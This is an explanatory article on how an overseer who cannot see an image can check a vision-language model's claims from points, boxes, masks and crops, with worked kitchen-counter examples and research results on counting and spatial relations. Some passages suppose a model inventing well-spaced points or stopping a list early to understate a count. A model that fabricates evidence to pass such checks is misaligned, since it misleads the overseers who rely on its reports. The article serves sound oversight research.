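# Which visual evidence supports which claim, and why pointing cannot show absence

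## What an overseer can check without seeing the image

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. Such models are used to describe photographs, read forms and screenshots, and supply other programs with descriptions of what a camera shows. They also hallucinate, which means that their text disagrees with the image, such as by naming an object that is not there or getting a colour, number or position wrong. Anyone who has the image can catch these errors by looking at it. Here, an overseer is a person or model that must judge a claim about an image without seeing it.

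An overseer may lack the image for ordinary reasons. A text-only planning program may steer a robot using another model's description of the room, and a firm may store captions to avoid storing private photographs. Researchers have also deliberately withheld the image from a judge, in experiments where the judge listens to models that have it.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such an overseer loses by relying on description alone. Vision-language models wrote captions for 657 images, and a text-only language model used the captions to answer about fifty multiple-choice questions per image. Compared with answering from the image itself, strong proprietary models lost 9.2 to 16.4 percent and open-source models lost 11 to 32.4 percent. These losses come from omission and honest error, since the captioning models had no incentive to mislead. When the text-only model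 was given no caption, it should always have chosen "cannot answer", but it picked a different answer in about 7 percent of cases.

A longer caption would not help, because the overseer has nothing to test a sentence against. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that reports three people holding umbrellas. The sentence does not identify which parts of the image support it, and a model can write an equally fluent sentence without using the image. They therefore trained a model to attach coordinates to the objects it mentions. Localization outputs are coordinates or pieces of the image that a model gives to show where the image supports its claim.

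### Points, boxes, masks and crops

For example, a model given a photograph of a kitchen counter might list five mugs, at (120,610), (210,600), (330,620), (480,590) and (700,640). It might also list a kettle at [540,300,660,560], a toaster at [720,340,900,560] and a jar labeled FLOUR at [380,420,450,560]. Its output also includes the statement "there is no knife".

The numbers refer to a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in both directions, whatever the size of the photograph. The point (0,0) is the top left corner, x increases to the right, and y increases downward. The mugs, with y around 600, therefore appear lower than the kettle, whose box ends at y = 560. Since the grid stretches to fit the picture, its units may not be square. In a photograph 4000 pixels wide and 3000 high, one unit is four pixels wide and three pixels high.

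Each mug is marked with a point, a single (x, y) coordinate on the object. The kettle, toaster and jar have bounding boxes, rectangles [x1, y1, x2, y2] drawn tightly around an object, with the top left corner given first and the bottom right second. A mask is more exact because it is the set of pixels that belong to the object. Anyone who has a mask can derive a box and a point from it. Zhang and colleagues made their training data this way, drawing the box around the mask and placing the point at the interior position farthest from the mask's edge, which keeps it on the object even when the shape is awkward. The reverse doesn't work, because a point doesn't show the object's size and a box can include background, such as the wall that is probably in the corners of the kettle's box.

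A crop is a rectangular piece cut out of the image and passed on as pixels. The jar's four numbers only specify where to cut, so a text-only overseer can read them but can't view the resulting crop.

### Coordinate checks and region checks

A coordinate check is a test that uses only the numbers in a localization output, so a text-only model or a few lines of code can run it. Part of the check tests the format. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, every coordinate must lie between 0 and 1000, and a box must have x1 < x2 and y1 < y2. The more useful part compares the numbers with the sentence. Five different points agree with "five mugs". If the model had written "six mugs", the overseer would know that either the sentence or the list is wrong, though not which. For "the kettle is to the left of the toaster", the overseer can compare the centres of the two boxes, which are at x = 600 for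 the kettle and x = 810 for the toaster.

None of this arithmetic shows that there is a kettle. A model that invented five well-spaced points on an empty counter would pass the coordinate check for "five mugs", because the check tests only whether a claim contradicts its own evidence, not whether the evidence is real.

In a region check, someone looks at the marked region and says whether it shows what the model claimed. Zhang and colleagues built one into their data pipeline, where a checking model takes the raw image, an overlay of the candidate mask and a zoomed-in crop as input, and accepts or rejects the candidate. A human overseer can look at a crop if the arrangement allows it. An overseer with no image input has to rely on a second reader, which is a separate model, tool or person that sees only the marked region and reports on it.

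The overseer cannot verify the second reader's report either, but the report is still useful, partly because the second reader has a smaller task. It only has to say what text it sees in the crop of the jar, about 1 percent of the picture's area, whereas the original model had to survey the whole counter.

The overseer can also question the reader without revealing the model's answer. If the overseer asks "What text is visible?" and the reader also answers FLOUR, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the overseer asks "Does the label read FLOUR?", a yes may only reflect the reader's tendency to say yes, which some models have. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) tested LLaVA v1 13B, a model from 2023, on thirty images, with two opposite yes/no questions about position for each. LLaVA answered half the questions correctly but never got both right for the same image, so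 it must have given the same answer to both every time. If it had been the reader, it would have confirmed both a claim and its opposite.

After asking an open question, the overseer must decide whether an answer of "navy" counts as "blue", which may be why practice varies. In *PInVerify* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must confirm they have found one particular object, the checking model receives a crop and verifies one attribute at a time, which keeps each question narrow. But the prompt also contains the expected value, so the model knows which answer would confirm a match. The model can answer "Unsure" when the angle or another object hides the attribute, and any second reader should have that option.

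This check can fail if the model under scrutiny supplies the crop itself, because the pixels could come from anywhere. A program that holds the original image should instead cut the crop from the coordinates. The check can also fail if the reader has the same weaknesses as the model, since it may misread the same label in the same way.

### Six types of claim

Which check works depends on what the model claimed. An existence claim is that an object of some kind is in the image, and a count claim is that there are exactly a given number of them. A spatial relation claim gives the position of one object relative to another. An attribute claim gives a property of an object, such as its colour, material or state. A written-text claim gives the letters or digits in the image. An absence claim is that nothing of a given kind is in the image, or in a stated part of it.

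There are practical grounds for separating text from attributes such as colour and shape, because reading it is a job for optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into text. The taxonomy of Yang and colleagues groups them together. *EviScene* (2026), a system for checking the factual content of images, instructs its perception model to note surfaces that bear text but not to transcribe the text, because a separate OCR stage does that. *TRACER* (2026), which ties the claims of tool-using agents to the tool outputs behind them, likewise lists separate tools for text, boxes, attributes of a region, and counts. One of the links it defines is quotation. For example, if OCR returns "Yamaha" and the claim is that the visible text reads "Yamaha", an overseer who trusts the OCR tool can verify the claim by comparing the two strings.

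Absence also needs its own type, because a checker that ignores negation will treat "There is no knife" as a claim that a knife is present. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected such denials from the captions of five models. CHAIR, a widely used metric, compares the objects a caption names with the objects annotated in the image. It counted between 30 and 68 percent of these denials as hallucinations, depending on the model that wrote the caption. A caption could therefore score lower for correctly reporting that an object is absent.

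| Claim type and example | Usual format | What the coordinate check settles | What is left to the region check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: "there is a kettle" | One point or box | The model has committed itself to a place inside the image | Whether the thing there is a kettle |
| Count: "there are five mugs" | One point per object | The number of points matches the number in the sentence, and no point repeats | Whether each point is on a different mug; unmarked mugs need a look at the rest of the image |
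| Spatial relation: "the kettle is left of the toaster" | Two boxes | The order of the boxes from left to right or top to bottom | Whether each box holds the named object and fits it |
| Attribute: "the kettle is red" | Crop | Only that the region is valid | The attribute itself, and whether the object is a kettle |
| Written text: "the label reads FLOUR" | Crop | Only that the region is valid | The letters |
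| Absence: "there is no knife" | None | Nothing | There is no marked region to look at |

An overseer can check less from the coordinates alone further down the table. Once someone has confirmed the two objects, the coordinates are enough to check a spatial relation between them. For an attribute or a label, they only show a second reader where to look. The last row is empty because pointing to a location can show only what is there.

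### Fact-checkers that sort claims by type

Automatic fact-checkers for image descriptions already use different tools to check different claims. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a pipeline that corrects a model's description after it is written. A language model picks out the objects the description mentions and writes questions about them. An object detector, Grounding DINO, checks whether each object exists and counts how many there are. BLIP-2, a visual question-answering model, answers the questions about attributes. The pipeline turns the results into plain statements, and GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites the description to fit them, attaching a bounding box to each object.

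GPT-3.5-turbo works here from text and coordinates alone, so it is in effect an overseer. The detector and BLIP-2 look at the image for it, although both have the whole image rather than a marked region. The prompt for the questions specifies simple questions about one entity and warns against assuming that the description is true, which addresses the worry about leading a reader.

On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, the pipeline raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 54.67 to 85.33 percent in the easiest setting. On MME, another yes/no benchmark, scored out of 200 per topic, it roughly doubled LLaVA's colour score, from 78.33 to 155, but barely changed its position score, from 53.33 to 55. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 reasons poorly about position and that the language model may not have understood the boxes well enough to work out positions itself.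 The design also contributed, because it sent position to the question-answering model like any other attribute, although many claims about position could be checked by subtracting coordinates the detector had already produced.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, added a tool for reading written text and a web search for checking facts about the world. In their system, UNIHD, a vision-language model selects the tools for each claim, then judges the claim using both the tool outputs and the original image. Its judge therefore differs from the overseer discussed here, which doesn't see the image. The tools helped most with written text and world facts. They helped little with attributes, plausibly, as Chen and colleagues note, because UNIHD had no separate attribute tool and put those questions to the same model that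 acted as judge, which provides only a weak second reading. They also show a case where the judge kept its initial answer even though the tool returned correct evidence. This is a risk with any judge that has already interpreted the image itself.

Two pipelines from 2026 moved position out of the attribute category. *Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into existence, count, colour and position, and picks the evidence by type. It counts masks for a count, compares the centres of boxes for a position, and inspects a crop along with the full image for a colour. The judge, again a vision-language model, must cite the evidence and return "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient". With Qwen3-VL 8B, a much stronger model than those Woodpecker corrected, the position score on MME rose from 168.33 to 180 and the count score from 175 to 186.67, while colour stayed at 193.33.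 Checking was slow, averaging almost 19 seconds per question compared with 0.78 for the model alone.

RelCheck builds more directly on Woodpecker. Patil and colleagues kept its claim-generation stages, used newer models in several roles, and added relations, some computed from box coordinates and others predicted by a trained model. LLaVA's position score rose to 135 with RelCheck, compared with 103.3 with their rebuilt Woodpecker. The sample is small. The two systems disagreed on 21 of the 60 position questions, and RelCheck was right on 13 of those. Still, the coordinate layer produced evidence for 52 of the 60 position questions and none of the count questions, so it was active on the type of question where the gain appeared.

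The same experiments show that a claim such as "there is no knife" can be wrong even when the detector finds no knife. Both correction pipelines treat an empty detector result as grounds for answering "no". On POPE, RelCheck answered "yes" for 79.6 percent of the objects that were in the picture, so it reported about one in five as absent. Uncorrected LLaVA answered "yes" for 98.2 percent of them, but it said "yes" to most questions. On counts, RelCheck and the rebuilt Woodpecker tied at 146.7, because both took their counts from the same detector and the added relations carry no information about number.

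## Points as evidence for counts

To count the mugs on a counter, a model has to tell them apart, but it does not need to know where each one begins and ends, so one point per mug is enough. A box would add each mug's width and height, which do not affect the count. Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *PointArena* that a point is precise without depending on an object's outline, and that people can judge it directly. Whether models learn to count better from points than from boxes is a separate question.

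A list of points also breaks one large claim into several small ones. A reader can check "there is a mug at (480,590)" by looking at one place, but can check a bare "there are five mugs" only by counting again. If the count is wrong because a point is wrong, the reader can find the error by checking each point.

### Checking a count step by step

Suppose there really are five mugs, at the positions the model gave before, but this time the model outputs the points (120,610), (210,600), (330,620), (365,615) and (480,590). The mug at (330,620) has two points, one on its body and one on its handle, and the mug at (700,640) has none. The model still outputs "there are five mugs".

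The overseer first checks that the list has one point per object and a label for what the points mark, then counts the points and compares the total with the number in the sentence. Both numbers are five. No two points are identical, and every coordinate lies between 0 and 1000.

The overseer next checks for near-duplicates, which are two points so close together that they may be on the same object. It measures the distance between every pair of points, or ten pairs for five points. Because the grid units may not be square, it should first convert the coordinates to pixels using the photograph's width and height. At 4000 by 3000 pixels, (330,620) and (365,615) are 140 pixels apart horizontally and 15 vertically, or about 141 in a straight line. The next closest pair is 361 pixels apart.

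That gap is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't conclusive, because two small cups side by side could produce the same numbers. No fixed threshold would work for every image, because a point contains no information about size. A distance of 141 pixels might span half the width of a mug in the foreground but several mugs at the far end of a long room.

The last step is a region check on each point. A program that holds the original image cuts out the area around the point, marks the point, and asks the second reader what is under the mark. For the suspicious pair, it should show both marks in one picture and ask how many objects they are on. The program also has to choose how much of the surroundings to include, because the reader may see only a patch of glazed ceramic if the crop is too tight, or describe a neighboring mug if it is too loose.

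Here the reader answers that both points are on the same mug, so the overseer strikes one out, leaving four. The model's sentence was true, but its evidence supported only "at least four mugs", because no point in the list marks the fifth.

### Where a point is ambiguous

The same point can mark a part or a whole. One PointArena task is to point to "the handle used for pouring". A point on a jug's handle would be a correct answer, and it would also be a correct answer to "point to the jug". The coordinates are identical, so the overseer can tell only from the label whether the model meant the handle or the jug.

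Even when every point is on a real object, the count can be wrong if the unit is unclear. A teapot with its lid beside it could be one object or two, and so could a cup on a saucer. Five points might therefore be right under one reading of the question and wrong under another. The overseer can avoid some of this ambiguity by fixing the unit in advance, for example by asking for mugs and saying that saucers do not count.

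In a stack of plates, most of each plate is hidden, so the model has to put its points on a row of thin rims. Those points will be close together even if they are all correct, so the near-duplicate test will flag the whole stack. A second reader may also find it hard to tell whether two marks are on the same plate. When objects touch, a small error in the coordinates can move a point onto the neighbouring object.

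Partly hidden objects also need care, because the middle of an object may be behind something else. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) prepared photographs of objects on tables and floors for a counting experiment. They took the centroid of each object's mask, which is the average position of its pixels. Since the centroid can fall outside the visible part of the object, they moved the point to the nearest pixel in the mask.

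### Matching points to objects

Researchers who have the image and the true masks can score a list of points exactly. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a family of open models trained to point, does this in two stages. The first stage pairs the model's points with the true objects, one to one, using an assignment algorithm that minimizes the total distance between partners. The second stage checks whether each paired point is inside its object's mask. If it is, the point is a true positive (TP). Any other point is a false positive (FP), and any object not paired with a true positive is a false negative (FN).

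The one-to-one rule exposes double-counting. Without it, both points on the mug at (330,620) would score as correct because both are on a mug. The rule instead matches the surplus point to the mug at (700,640). That point lies far outside the second mug's mask, so it becomes a false positive, and the second mug becomes a false negative.

Two ratios summarize the result. Precision is the share of points that are good, TP/(TP+FP), and recall is the share of objects that have a good point, TP/(TP+FN). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall). Substituting the two ratios gives

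F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

In the example, TP is 4, FP is 1 and FN is 1, so F1 is 8/10, or 0.8. F1 is undefined when the object is absent and the model gives no points, because every term is then zero. Deitke and colleagues scored questions about absent objects separately, giving 1 if the model said the object was not in the image and 0 if it did not.

The total can be right even though F1 is only 0.8. The number of points is TP + FP and the number of objects is TP + FN, so wrong points and missed objects cancel out whenever FP equals FN. The table shows this for several lists a model might give for the five mugs.

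| The model's list | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Total | What checking the points reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point on each mug | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 5, correct | No error |
| One mug marked twice, another missed | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 5, correct | The duplicate, but not the missed mug |
| One mug marked twice, none missed | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 6, wrong | The duplicate |
| One mug missed | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 4, wrong | No error |

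Of the four lists, the only one with a correct total and a bad point has the lowest F1. The last row is the most troublesome for an overseer because its total is wrong even though every point passes inspection.

PointArena's main benchmark, Point-Bench, has 982 image-question pairs and uses a stricter rule. A list passes only if it has as many points as there are targets and every target's mask contains at least one of them. If the masks do not overlap, any list with a duplicate or stray point fails. The example fails because no point falls in the fifth mug's mask. This score is more useful for a claim about an exact number, since a list that is 80 percent right does not establish that there are five mugs.

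An overseer without the image can't calculate any of these scores for the list it has been given. The scores measure how a model performed on other images, which helps establish how much to trust its lists before anyone inspects them.

### Why the overseer should count the points itself

A model that points to objects and then states a total gives two answers to the same question: the number of points and the stated total. Alghisi and colleagues compared the two in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two versions of each model on the same images and questions. One version learned to answer with only a number, and the other learned to write the coordinates of every object and then the number.

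The images were very simple. Each showed coloured shapes on a black background, with every shape in its own cell of a nine-by-nine grid and none touching or overlapping. The training images each contained one to nine shapes. On new images in that range, both versions of every model gave the right number at least 93 percent of the time.

The versions' results differed on images with 10 to 18 shapes. The table gives percentages of those images, and "final number" means the total the model wrote after its points.

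| Model | Direct answer correct | Final number correct | Number of points correct | Final number agrees with points | Every point correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32 | 20 | 82 | 21 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32 | 47 | 95 | 49 | 88 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 31 | 72 | 92 | 78 | 81 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 45 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 98 |

Counting the emitted points gave the right answer for 82 to 98 percent of the images, compared with 31 to 45 percent for the direct answers. In the most extreme case, the smallest model usually produced the right number of points and then wrote a different total underneath them. This may be because training never required it to write a total above nine, whereas it could lengthen a list of coordinates one point at a time.

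When the stated total disagrees with the list of points, the total is more likely to be wrong, at least for models like these. The overseer should therefore count the points instead of relying on the stated total. Comparing the two is still useful because a mismatch suggests careless output, but a match adds very little evidence that the count is right.

In tests by Alghisi and colleagues on images with one to nine shapes, models got their final number by adding up the listed coordinates, without checking the image again. When the researchers gave the models the true coordinates and replaced the image with a black one, accuracy moved by about 1 percentage point at most. When they instead removed one coordinate at a time, accuracy fell by at least 81 percentage points. The models did not notice the missing object, even though they could have found it in the image.

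A further test shows that a model's count can agree with its points even when the points are wrong. The researchers trained the models on images with up to three irrelevant shapes and tested them on images with nine. The final counts of Qwen2.5-VL 3B and LLaVA-OneVision matched their own points more than 99 percent of the time, but only about 70 percent of their lists of points were entirely correct.

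Readers still need to inspect the points after counting them. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the number of points was right in 95 percent of the larger images, but the whole list was right in only 88 percent. In about 7 percent of these images, then, at least one point was wrong but the errors cancelled out in the total, as in the mug example. The same happened in about 11 percent for LLaVA-OneVision.

On the images with 10 to 18 shapes, three of the four models pointed more accurately in the left part of the image, while InternVL was almost equally accurate everywhere. An overseer who knows that a model is less accurate on the right can have the second reader check that side first for objects the model missed.

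Giving locations helped the models more than just listing objects one by one. Alghisi and colleagues trained another version of each model to write an "X" for every object in place of its coordinates. These models still scored above 97 percent on up to nine shapes, but with more shapes their accuracy dropped by 60 points or more. A row of Xs also wouldn't help an overseer check the count, because it doesn't show where the objects are.

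### Photographs and models without training in pointing

The results on photographs are much worse. Alghisi and colleagues trained the same models on photographs with 1 to 10 objects and tested them on 510 photographs with 11 to 20. Counting the points gave the right answer for only 16 to 34 percent of the test photographs, while direct answers were right for 2 to 19 percent. Counting the points is therefore still better than asking for the number directly, but in a crowded photograph the result will usually be wrong.

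Crowding seems to be a large part of the difficulty. On photographs with at most 10 objects, the models that pointed first gave the right final number 76 to 82 percent of the time. In photographs with more objects, the objects were often stacked or partly hidden, and their positions were less evenly spread than in the synthetic images. The masks also came without names, so the question was only "How many objects are there?", which leaves it unclear what counts as one object, as with the teapot and its lid.

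The advantage of points also depends on training. Alghisi and colleagues asked models to point without fine-tuning them first. On images with 10 to 18 shapes, counting the points gave the right answer at most 16 percent of the time, and every model did better by answering directly. Qwen2.5-VL 7B mostly gave coordinates outside the image, which a coordinate check would catch. Molmo 7B, one of the models from *Molmo and PixMo*, had already learned to point. On images with up to nine shapes, it was right 53 percent of the time when it answered directly and almost always when it pointed first.

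An overseer should therefore find out whether a model has had this training before relying on its lists. If it has not, the stated total may be the better guess, but it gives the overseer no evidence to inspect.

### Numbered points and current accuracy

The Molmo models reduce the risk of a mismatched total by numbering their points. In the original format, the number of the last point is also the count. *Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbering and gives every distinct object its own index, starting at 1, followed by coordinates from 0 to 1000. An object keeps its index across images or video frames, so an overseer should count the different indices. Counting coordinates would count an object again each time it reappears.

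When points are numbered, a reader can easily check that the numbers have no gaps and that the last one equals the total. But this check won't reveal that a model has mistaken a handle for another mug, because the handle gets the next number and the list still has no gaps.

MolmoPoint, a newer model that the research institute Ai2 released in March 2026, points by selecting parts of the image instead of writing coordinates as digits. *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model selects a patch of the image, then a smaller square of 14 by 14 pixels within it, and finally one of nine positions in that square. Software converts the choice into coordinates, so the overseer can run the same checks as before.

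On the test from *Molmo and PixMo*, the 8-billion-parameter MolmoPoint reached a precision of 89.3 percent, a recall of 90.4 percent and an F1 of 89.2 percent. Molmo 2 at the same size had an F1 of 85.2 percent. Clark, Yang and colleagues also tested general-purpose models of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6 percent, so a model that is good at other visual tasks may still point poorly.

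MolmoPoint did less well on Point-Bench, passing 70.7 percent of all questions and 74.5 percent of those about counting, while people passed 89.1 and 95.6 percent. These scores are lower than the F1 score partly because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that at most one of three models had answered correctly, and partly because of the all-or-nothing rule. If a model found each object with a probability of 90.4 percent, and its misses were independent, it would find all five mugs only about 60 percent of the time. Real misses probably cluster in difficult images, so the figure for an ordinary kitchen may well be higher.

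Such scores also depend on how the model processes an image. The first Molmo models cut each image into at most 12 detailed pieces during training. When Deitke and colleagues had the 7B-D version use 36 pieces for finer detail, without retraining it, its pointing F1 fell from 74.3 to 58.1 percent.

To reduce near-duplicate points, MolmoPoint is prevented from choosing the same 14-pixel square twice. Clark, Yang and colleagues added this rule after noticing that two points in one square almost always marked the same thing. It stops the most obvious repeats, but the model could still mark a mug's body and its handle separately if the points fell in different squares. The rule could also block a legitimate second point on a thin, distant stack of plates.

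The model also has an explicit option to end its list of points. Ai2's *MolmoPoint* (2026) explains that without this option, the model would have to select another patch even when nothing relevant remained. In a version of the model with a shorter, simpler training run, removing the option raised the share of video questions with severe overcounting from 3.6 to 10.3 percent. The option seems to work well at limiting invented points. For the overseer, however, the end of the list is only the model's judgement that nothing is left to mark, and it comes with no coordinates.

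Clark, Yang and colleagues report that MolmoPoint is occasionally off by one when it counts many similar objects, and they show a picture in which it misses one of several plates. They suggest this is why it scored slightly lower than Molmo 2 on a counting test, 87.6 percent against 88.5, even though its points were more accurate.

### "At least five" and "no sixth"

"There are exactly five mugs" combines two claims, that there are at least five and that there is no sixth. Five points can establish the first, provided that a region check confirms a mug under each point and that no two points share a mug. The rest of the image does not matter for this claim, because there would still be at least five mugs if another were behind the toaster.

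The same five points do not show that there is no sixth mug. That is an absence claim about everything outside the marked places, and no one can point to a mug that isn't there. The overseer learns nothing about the rest of the counter by inspecting the five points.

The two halves correspond to the two kinds of error. False positives make the lower bound too high, but the overseer can find them by inspecting each point. False negatives are objects not counted in the lower bound, and nothing in the list of points shows that they were missed. A model could therefore understate the number of mugs by stopping early, but to exaggerate it, the model would have to place false points that a second reader could catch.

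Whether a lower bound is enough depends on what the overseer needs to know. If four guests are coming for coffee, four correct points show that there are enough mugs, and it doesn't matter if others were missed. If a robot has to report that it cleared every mug off the counter, a lower bound is almost useless, because the overseer needs to know whether any are left. A claim such as "fewer than ten" also needs an upper bound, which no number of points can provide.

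An exact count claims both a minimum and a maximum, and the overseer should record the two separately. After five successful region checks on the original list, the overseer can record "at least five mugs" as confirmed. "No sixth mug" should be recorded alongside it as the model's unsupported claim until someone has searched the rest of the picture.

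## Paired boxes as evidence for spatial relations

"The kettle is left of the toaster" is easier to support than "there are exactly five mugs" because it concerns only two objects. The model can mark both, and an object it overlooked elsewhere on the counter can't make the claim false. A superlative such as "the leftmost" is harder to support because it compares one object with all the others.

A claim about a spatial relation needs a box around each object. A box around the kettle alone supports "there is a kettle", but it gives the overseer no second position to compare. With two boxes, a second reader only has to confirm what is in each crop, and the overseer works out the relation by comparing the boxes. The reader therefore doesn't have to answer the kind of position question that LLaVA couldn't answer reliably.

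### Turning a relation into arithmetic

Each box lists its left, top, right and bottom edges, in that order. The kettle's box is [540,300,660,560] and the toaster's is [720,340,900,560]. The kettle's right edge, at 660, is 60 units to the left of the toaster's left edge, at 720, so the whole kettle is to the left of the toaster in the picture.

For the other tests, suppose the model also gave boxes for a wall clock, [560,60,640,180], and for the label on the flour jar, [390,470,440,510].

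| Claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A is left of B | A.x2 < B.x1 | Kettle and toaster: 660 < 720 |
| A is above B | A.y2 < B.y1 | Clock and kettle: 180 < 300 |
| A is inside B | B.x1 ≤ A.x1 and A.x2 ≤ B.x2, and the same for y | Label and jar: 380 ≤ 390, 440 ≤ 450, 420 ≤ 470 and 510 ≤ 560 |
| A and B overlap | A.x1 < B.x2 and B.x1 < A.x2, and the same for y | Kettle and toaster: 720 < 660 is false, so they do not overlap |
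| A is nearer to B than to C | The gap from A to B is smaller than the gap from A to C, in pixels | Kettle, toaster and jar: 240 < 360 |

The edge test for "left of" is strict. If the toaster stood partly behind the kettle, their boxes would overlap and the test would fail, even though most people would still say the kettle is left of the toaster. Comparing the centres of the boxes, as in the first section, allows for this overlap. An overseer can use both tests, accepting the claim if the edge test passes, rejecting it if the centres are in the wrong order, and treating any other case as undecided.

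Paired boxes can show that one object's outline lies within another's in the image, but not that one object is inside the other. The label's box is inside the jar's box, but the label is on the jar, and the flour inside the jar may not be visible. A mug in front of the toaster could also have a box entirely within the toaster's. But a spoon in a mug usually sticks out of the top, so its box extends beyond the mug's even though the spoon is in the mug.

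"Nearer than" depends on how the overseer measures distance. In the 4000 by 3000 photograph, the toaster is nearer to the kettle than the jar is when measured from edge to edge, at 240 pixels against 360. The jar is nearer when measured from centre to centre, at about 762 pixels against 842, because the toaster is wide and its centre is far from its edge. The overseer should therefore choose a measure before it sees the numbers. Edge-to-edge distance is probably closer to what people mean when they ask which object is beside the kettle.

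### A fence and a train in the same place

Some errors are visible from the box coordinates alone. In *Where and Why Is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined the data other researchers used to train TreeVGR, a model that writes boxes into its reasoning. In one sample, the question is which vehicle is to the right of a fence. The reasoning contains the same box, [140,69,470,258], for the fence and the vehicle, followed by the conclusion that the vehicle is to the right of the fence. The final answer is "Train".

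An overseer can reject this evidence without seeing the picture. For the vehicle to be entirely to the right of the fence, its left edge would have to be to the right of the fence's right edge, but the vehicle's left edge is at x = 140 and the fence's right edge is at x = 470. The weaker test, that the vehicle's centre is to the right of the fence's centre, also fails because both centres are at x = 305. No choice of units or threshold would help, because the two boxes are identical.

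The answer may still be correct, but these boxes don't support it, so the overseer should ask for new ones or treat the relation as unsupported. The check wouldn't catch a more carefully invented box, such as one that places a train at [500,60,900,260]. Exposing that would take a region check.

Two different objects, such as a painting and its frame, can occasionally share a box correctly. A program should therefore flag identical boxes in general, but reject them when the claim places one object left of, right of, above or below the other.

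### How much box error the conclusion tolerates

A model's boxes are rarely exact, but the strict test depends on only two of the eight numbers, the kettle's right edge (660) and the toaster's left edge (720). The gap shrinks if the kettle really extends further right or the toaster further left, but the kettle is still entirely on the left as long as those two errors add up to less than 60 units. This is certain if each edge is off by less than 30 units, which is 120 pixels in the photograph, or a quarter of the kettle's width. An error that moves both boxes by the same amount in the same direction doesn't affect the result.

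Researchers usually report the accuracy of a box as its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. Zhang and colleagues used this measure to reward their model for accurate boxes during training. An overseer can also use it to work out how accurate the boxes need to be for a particular claim.

Suppose each box has an IoU of at least t with the true one. If a box has width w, the true edge can be at most w(1/t − 1) further out than the stated edge, and it reaches that limit only when the other three edges are exact. The kettle is 120 units wide and the toaster 180, so in the worst case the two errors together close the gap by

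120(1/t − 1) + 180(1/t − 1) = 300(1/t − 1).

This is less than 60 when t is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The order of the centres is much more robust. The centres are 210 units apart, and each can shift by at most half as much as an edge, so an IoU above about 0.42 is enough. Mediocre boxes can therefore show which object is on the left, but fairly good boxes are needed to prove that there is a gap.

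Other relations have less room for error. The label's box is only 10 units inside the jar's on either side, so a slightly misplaced edge would make the containment test fail. If the model swaps the names of the kettle and the toaster, the conclusion will be backwards however wide the margin is and however accurate the boxes are, so the region check has to identify the object in each box.

### When two points are enough

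Two points are enough when the objects are far apart relative to their size and the claim is only about left and right, or up and down, in the picture. One sample that Yan and colleagues prepared is about where a knife is relative to a cake. The cake's point is at (516,472) and the knife's is at (81,480), so they are 435 units apart horizontally. If the cake's point is near its middle, the cake would have to be about 870 units wide, nearly the full width of the photograph, to reach the knife's point.

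For the kettle and the toaster, points at the centres of the boxes would also support "left of". They would not show the gap of 60, because two points that far apart could equally be on overlapping objects. Models trained to write points have generally done about as well on spatial benchmarks as models trained to write boxes, but that doesn't mean points and boxes give an overseer equal evidence.

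Containment, overlap and relative size depend on the objects' extent, which points don't show. The overseer can calculate from the boxes that the toaster is wider than the kettle (180 units to 120) and that the kettle is taller (260 to 220).

### Overlapping boxes and contact

Boxes can overlap even when the objects are far apart. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model gives a blue mug the box [131,138,440,502] and a brown chair the box [0,2,204,670]. The shared region is 73 units wide and 364 high, almost a quarter of the mug's box. Yet in its reasoning, the model places the chair in the background. The boxes overlap because the mug and the chair lie in similar directions from the camera, so the overlap does not show that they touch.

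Two objects can also have overlapping boxes without overlapping in the picture. A ladle leaning diagonally against a wall has a large box that contains mostly wall, and a mug standing in an empty corner of that box would overlap the box but not the ladle.

Masks remove this second problem. A program can check whether any pixel of one object is next to a pixel of the other. If a strip of background separates the masks everywhere, the visible parts of the objects do not touch. Zhang and colleagues store their masks as run-length encodings, which record a mask as lengths of consecutive pixels. Software can compare these directly, so the overseer doesn't need to look at the masks.

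If the masks share a border, the objects may be touching, or one may be in front of the other. If someone held a mug in front of a distant chair, the two masks would border each other just as closely as if the mug were resting on the chair. To tell which is true, the overseer needs depth data or a second reader to check the border for signs of contact, such as a shadow where one object rests on the other.

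Paired boxes are much better evidence against contact than for it. If both objects are fully visible and their boxes are accurate, a clear gap between the boxes means that the objects don't touch. The gap of 60 is good evidence against "the kettle is touching the toaster", but no amount of overlap would have proved that they touch. If something hides part of either object, they could still be touching behind it.

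### Depth, true distance and whose left

The boxes give positions in a flat picture, while claims about a room are often about three dimensions. The kettle's centre is at y = 430 and the mugs are at around y = 600, so the kettle is above the mugs in the picture. But they all stand on the same counter, and the mugs appear lower because they are nearer to the camera, which points slightly down.

That suggests a rough test for depth. If two objects stand on the same level surface and an upright camera looks at it from above, the one whose box ends lower in the picture is usually nearer. The kettle and the toaster both end at y = 560, so they are probably about equally far away. The test fails for the clock on the wall, for anything stacked on something else, and for any object whose base is hidden. The overseer would also need someone to confirm that the objects share a surface, which can't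 be determined from the numbers.

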